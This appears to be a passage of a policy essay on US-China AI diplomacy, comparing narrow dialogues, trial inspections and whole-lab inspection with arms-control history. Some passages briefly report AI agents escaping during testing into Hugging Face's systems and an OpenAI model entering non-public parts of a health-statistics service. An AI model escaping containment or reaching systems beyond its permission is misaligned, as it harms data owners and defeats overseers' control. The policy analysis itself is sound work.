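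AI systems can combine harmless-looking records with satellite images, job openings and scientific publications, and draw conclusions that no single source supports. A government would also have to consider what a rival might learn from stored records with tools available ten years later. The government might therefore offer less data, which would leave more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country could cite this doubt to demand stricter verification, which would require more access and increase the fear of spying.

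Better analysis lowers both the amount of access an inspector needs and the amount a host can safely allow, so it shrinks the room for agreement only if the second falls faster. Daley measures neither. His argument gets some support from Kimpson and colleagues, who could rule out most hidden computation only by assuming that inspectors could re-run the declared work. The INF Treaty's scanner at Votkinsk, which measured missiles without revealing their design, is evidence against his argument.

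Even with a good instrument, people could still disagree about how much doubt is acceptable. Opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions most favourable to muffling an explosion in a cavity and treated any remaining chance of cheating as disqualifying, while supporters stressed how difficult the muffling would be. Daley expects the same dispute over compute thresholds. Governments would have to decide how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to find, with what probability and how soon, and when better training methods had made the threshold obsolete.

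His first remedy is to design monitoring that keeps evidence of compliance separate from all other information. The inspected country should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed, and experts should test how much someone could infer from repeated requests. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six limited tasks, but not against a hostile government. These rules also could not stop intelligence agencies from combining the results with their own information.

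Daley would also have independent experts test claims about cheating before anyone uses them politically. The two sides would agree on which threats to study, the experts would disclose their funding, and other teams would repeat the work. A jointly trusted panel would handle the sensitive parts in secret and publish only its conclusions and their uncertainty. This would make it harder to raise a new technical objection whenever an agreement was close, provided both governments trusted the panel.

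If inspectors found a violation, they would need a fast way to challenge it and a range of penalties, such as tighter inspections or the loss of market access. Daley wants checks during training, because a system that detects a run only after someone has copied the finished model gives no useful warning.

Daley also recommends that laboratories, chip makers and government agencies from different countries start testing monitoring methods together before negotiations begin. AI is developing too quickly for anything like the two decades of seismic trials that preceded the test ban, so he suggests short rounds of testing that participants can revise, perhaps starting unofficially. Even the five years that Harack and colleagues allow would be a long time. Over five years, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 32 if it halved every year, and by a factor of 100,000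 if it fell tenfold every year.

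## Proposals to start small with an AI agreement, and the objections

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and major military operations. None of these agreements limits training runs or any other part of AI development, or gives either government access to the other's laboratories. Some analysts think narrow cooperation like this is the right place to start. Others think the danger calls for a much stronger agreement and that governments could already verify one.

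### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its controls on chip exports. Singer considers the talks a failure. A newsletter article, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the talks with leading to the November 2024 statement in which President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

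Neither government can check whether the other is keeping that promise. Satellites cannot show whether an officer or a computer program would order a launch, and inspectors would have to examine the command systems that both countries guard most closely. But a government that secretly handed the decision to a machine would endanger itself, so it has little reason to cheat. Western governments reasoned in much the same way about the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union violated in secret.

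The promise also leaves a lot undefined. An AI system that sorts radar warnings could influence a decision to launch without making it. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He suggests the two governments examine each step of a nuclear decision to identify specific risks and extend the principle of human control to other strategic weapons.

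Official talks then stopped for two years. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. The talks began in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The only part of the May agreement that anyone could verify was whether the officials met, and they met more than two months late.

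During Xi's visit to Washington that September, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".

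Each government can easily test whether the other answers when contacted, but not whether it is reporting what it should, since silence might mean that nothing has gone wrong or that somebody has decided to keep quiet. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service. OpenAI disclosed this itself, but the September agreement leaves it unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about a similar case. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the governments have not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

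As of 17 November the governments had not announced a date for that month's round of talks, and neither appears to have announced since that it took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism in its account of the meeting, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted.

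The most definite result came from Bessent the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down drones would break the first rule but probably not the second. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Verifying it would be at least as hard as verifying the nuclear promise of 2024.

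Still, the two governments have extended a principle from nuclear weapons to major military operations, as Sun had hoped. This is some evidence of momentum, though so far only in their declarations.

### The case for a narrow start

Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the two governments trust each other too little for a sweeping agreement. In *Beyond the AI Race*, she proposes that they start with a few shared problems. They could compare methods of testing AI for safety, rehearse what they would do if a system failed, agree on terminology and arrange ways to communicate about incidents. She worries most that one side might mistake an accident for an attack. If an AI system accidentally disrupted a power grid, the affected government might have very little time to decide whether the disruption was deliberate.

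Four months later, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggested that the two governments start by addressing misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists. They could also list kinds of infrastructure that should be protected from AI-enabled cyberattacks. For emergencies, she would begin with named contacts in the relevant agencies and gradually develop a fuller crisis system. She cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers contained it with the help of an openly available Chinese model.

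Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, also wants narrow talks. They would focus on how to test models for extreme risks, for example by having specialists try to make a model misbehave before its release. Neither side would share specialist biological knowledge or the exact prompts that make models reveal sensitive data. He thinks the talks have a better chance than in 2024 because Chinese researchers have since developed their own tests for extreme risks. But he rejects any deal that trades chips for safety promises, and considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable.

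His Carnegie colleague Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes what he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and they would share methods that helped. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Sheehan thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to have it. Officials could not simply trust each other's assurances, but they could often tell from a serious conversation whether the other side had thought hard about a risk.

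Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus and concedes that his approach may not be enough. So the case for these talks does not depend much on their building momentum toward a larger agreement. A better safety test in Shanghai would be worth having even if it never led to a treaty. Critics would have to show that the talks make a stronger agreement less likely, or that they achieve too little to justify the effort.

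The talks have already become tied to disputes over trade and chips, a problem their supporters foresaw. Sheehan warned against using the dialogue to bargain over chip exports, yet the governments held the first session as part of their trade negotiations. Xiao advised them to avoid new technology restrictions just before a meeting, but Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit.

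### Starting with incomplete inspections

In 2023, Baker argued that governments should start small by building a limited verification system for AI, not just holding talks. The system would come with legal powers and precedents that let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. Officials and companies would learn, while the stakes were low, whether they could accept the cost and the loss of secrecy. Engineers would also have to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing users' data.

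The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, is an example of how this might work. Its inspections at first covered only research reactors and later all of a country's nuclear facilities. But inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. In response, governments greatly strengthened the system, partly through additional agreements that made it much easier to investigate undeclared sites. Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system.

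This example supports Baker's argument, because when governments finally wanted tougher inspections they already had an agency, trained inspectors and legal agreements to build on. It also shows that an incomplete system can reassure governments while somebody cheats where nobody inspects. Governments were lucky that every nuclear weapons programme these inspections missed came to light, or ended, before it had produced a weapon, which gave them time to correct the mistake. But an AI developer that finished a dangerous model in secret could copy it many times before anyone improved the inspections.

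The agreements between the United States and China contain almost nothing that Baker recommends. If a crisis now made both governments want an inspection system, their negotiators would have a communication channel and perhaps some useful contacts, but no inspectors, no declarations of chips or training runs, and no legal right to enter a data centre. In this respect the agreements are more like the 1963 test ban, which gave nobody any practice at inspections, than the INF Treaty.

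### The case for a strong agreement first

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before it is safe to do so. The draft rests on the view that if superintelligence could kill everyone, a partial agreement that stops terrorists from misusing today's models, or makes governments report accidents, would not prevent that.

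That argument depends on the belief behind it. Someone who thinks AI is more likely to cause serious but limited disasters, such as cyberattacks on hospitals, has good reason to value narrow measures. Even someone who fears extinction might accept them if they didn't delay a stronger agreement.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) answers a different objection, that governments must wait years for reliable verification technology. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would each work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access and could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but could not change anything. Many companies already keep such records, so they could simply give inspectors permission to read them. AI systems could search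 the files for signs of a violation, and inspectors could question staff.

Such inspectors could check compliance with rules on activities that a compute threshold would miss, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human supervision, or teaching a model certain skills after the main training run. Governments would use chip inventories to look for secret laboratories. The article concludes that only political will is missing.

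Whole-lab inspection would need little new technology, but it would require far more access than past arms inspections. The article compares it to letting American and Russian inspectors into each other's bases to count warheads. But those inspectors did not read the weapons laboratories' correspondence, and the Americans at Votkinsk could not enter the missile plant.

Supporters reply that AI companies cannot keep their secrets anyway. Employees change jobs and discuss discoveries widely within their companies, and governments can bribe staff or break into computers. If a rival will steal the research anyway, admitting inspectors does little extra harm. But a thief usually gets only part of what an inspector would see, and an inspector would also learn where a laboratory was vulnerable. The same article suggests that governments could sabotage each other's training runs if inspections broke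 down, and inspectors' knowledge would make that easier. The US government's tighter chip controls and its complaints that Chinese companies copy American models suggest that it still thinks it has an advantage worth protecting.

Suitable institutions are missing as well as political will. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has an institution that combines the ability to evaluate models with authority over national security. Xiao similarly says that companies and universities have most of the expertise while governments have the authority. Leaders might be able to solve this problem quickly if they wanted to. The United States had its On-Site Inspection Agency ready within about six months, though that agency had a finished treaty to follow.

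### Would a small agreement get in the way?

Supporters of a narrow start can argue that refusing it would gain nothing. Holding out for a comprehensive agreement makes sense only if one has a reasonable chance, and for now the chance is very small. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. The narrow agreements also leave developers no freer than before. An incident channel does not restrict any kind of research, so it is unlikely to push work from one kind to another, the displacement that did much to weaken the test ban as a limit on new weapons.

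AI Frontiers answers that political will could appear suddenly, for instance after mass unemployment or an attack with an AI-designed weapon. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

A small agreement would matter most at such a moment. Officials who wanted to avoid real limits could announce another round of the dialogue, much as Reagan's administration offered Congress better measurements of underground tests instead of a ban. But the channel and the contacts made through it would also let officials who wanted limits start negotiating within days. The outcome would probably depend more on who was in office than on the agreement itself.

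Both sides could reasonably support trial inspections. Each country might send inspectors to one company in the other for a few months, with access that the governments could widen later. This would give Baker's approach a real inspection system to expand. It would also test AI Frontiers' claim that companies have little left to hide, at much lower risk than opening every laboratory at once. It would not satisfy the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because companies could keep working towards superintelligence during the trial.

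### What could play the part of fallout

Strontium in milk gave people a reason to campaign against nuclear tests. The 1963 treaty removed much of that reason, but weapons work continued. AI already worries many Americans. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC found that 64 percent of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought development was too slow. In a September Quinnipiac poll reported by Our World in Data, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

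Candidates in the November elections mostly talked about more immediate problems. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, a review by the American law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Politicians may therefore feel the most pressure over harms they could reduce without limiting the most advanced models.

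The three issues differ in how easily a narrow law could settle them. Congress could make data-centre owners pay for the power lines and generators they need, which would protect households while the owners built as much as before. It could restrict chatbots for children without affecting how companies train their largest models. Like the test ban, these laws would end the harm that people notice and let the underlying activity continue.

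Job losses would be harder to separate from AI development. Retraining and unemployment pay could soften them, but if better models can do more kinds of work, the threat to jobs will grow as long as the models improve. The ozone hole similarly persisted after the first agreement and kept governments under pressure to do more. Workers might still demand compensation instead of limits on AI, and a government could pay it without slowing development.

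International talks could separate issues in the same way. Xiao thinks protecting children and managing the effects on jobs may be the least politically sensitive subjects for Washington and Beijing, and therefore the easiest place to show goodwill. But an agreement on these subjects may also satisfy voters without doing much to restrain the companies building the most powerful systems.

Nobody appears to have measured whether this kind of complacency occurs with AI. A researcher could tell a random half of a survey sample about a new law protecting children from chatbots, then ask everyone whether governments should limit the most powerful models. The climate experiments suggest that support for limits would fall only if people saw the law and the limits as answers to the same problem. People who worry about both children's use of chatbots and human extinction may see these as separate problems.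 If so, easing one worry should have little effect on the other.

The existing polls cannot settle the matter, because they show that concern is widespread but not how much of it would remain if bills fell and children were safer online. People who agree with a pollster that AI could threaten humanity may not campaign or change their vote over it. China's government has already introduced strict rules for companion chatbots and still calls for cooperation to keep AI under human control, which is slight evidence that such rules don't lead to complacency. But this is evidence about a government's priorities, and it gives little indication of how voters would respond.

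Incidents involving advanced models might create pressure that narrow laws could not relieve so easily. An AI agent that escapes from a test is a direct product of frontier development, as fallout was of atmospheric testing. But fallout returned with every series of tests and could be found in milk for years. Most people may forget an AI incident if a company contains it within a few days. A government might also respond to public alarm by pointing to the new communication channel.

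### Whether there is time for small steps

The partial nuclear test ban came 33 years before the comprehensive one. By then, a full ban was still worth having and had become easier to verify. Advocates of a staged AI agreement cannot count on either being true after a similar delay.

About 28 months passed between the Geneva talks of May 2024 and the next official AI dialogue. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by between two and ten times a year, it fell by a factor of about 5 to 200 over that period. If officials had sketched a computing threshold in Geneva, it would have needed drastic revision before they met again.

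Rapid progress in AI is another reason not to wait for a comprehensive treaty. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is still not in force after 30 years, and an AI treaty could be out of date long before enough countries ratified it. A narrow agreement can start sooner, and governments can tighten it quickly, as they did with the Montreal Protocol, if they schedule reviews and do not need every legislature to approve each change.

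Slowing AI development would give governments more time. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could use simple methods to enforce a slowdown for years while engineers developed better tools. In the test-ban negotiations, by contrast, American officials usually wanted reliable verification before they would accept a limit. The first limit on AI could be temporary and imperfectly verified, but unlike a dialogue, it would have to restrict something.

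None of the recent agreements includes a public timetable for moving from talks to limits. Trump and Xi have another chance to define their "minimum guardrails" in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.
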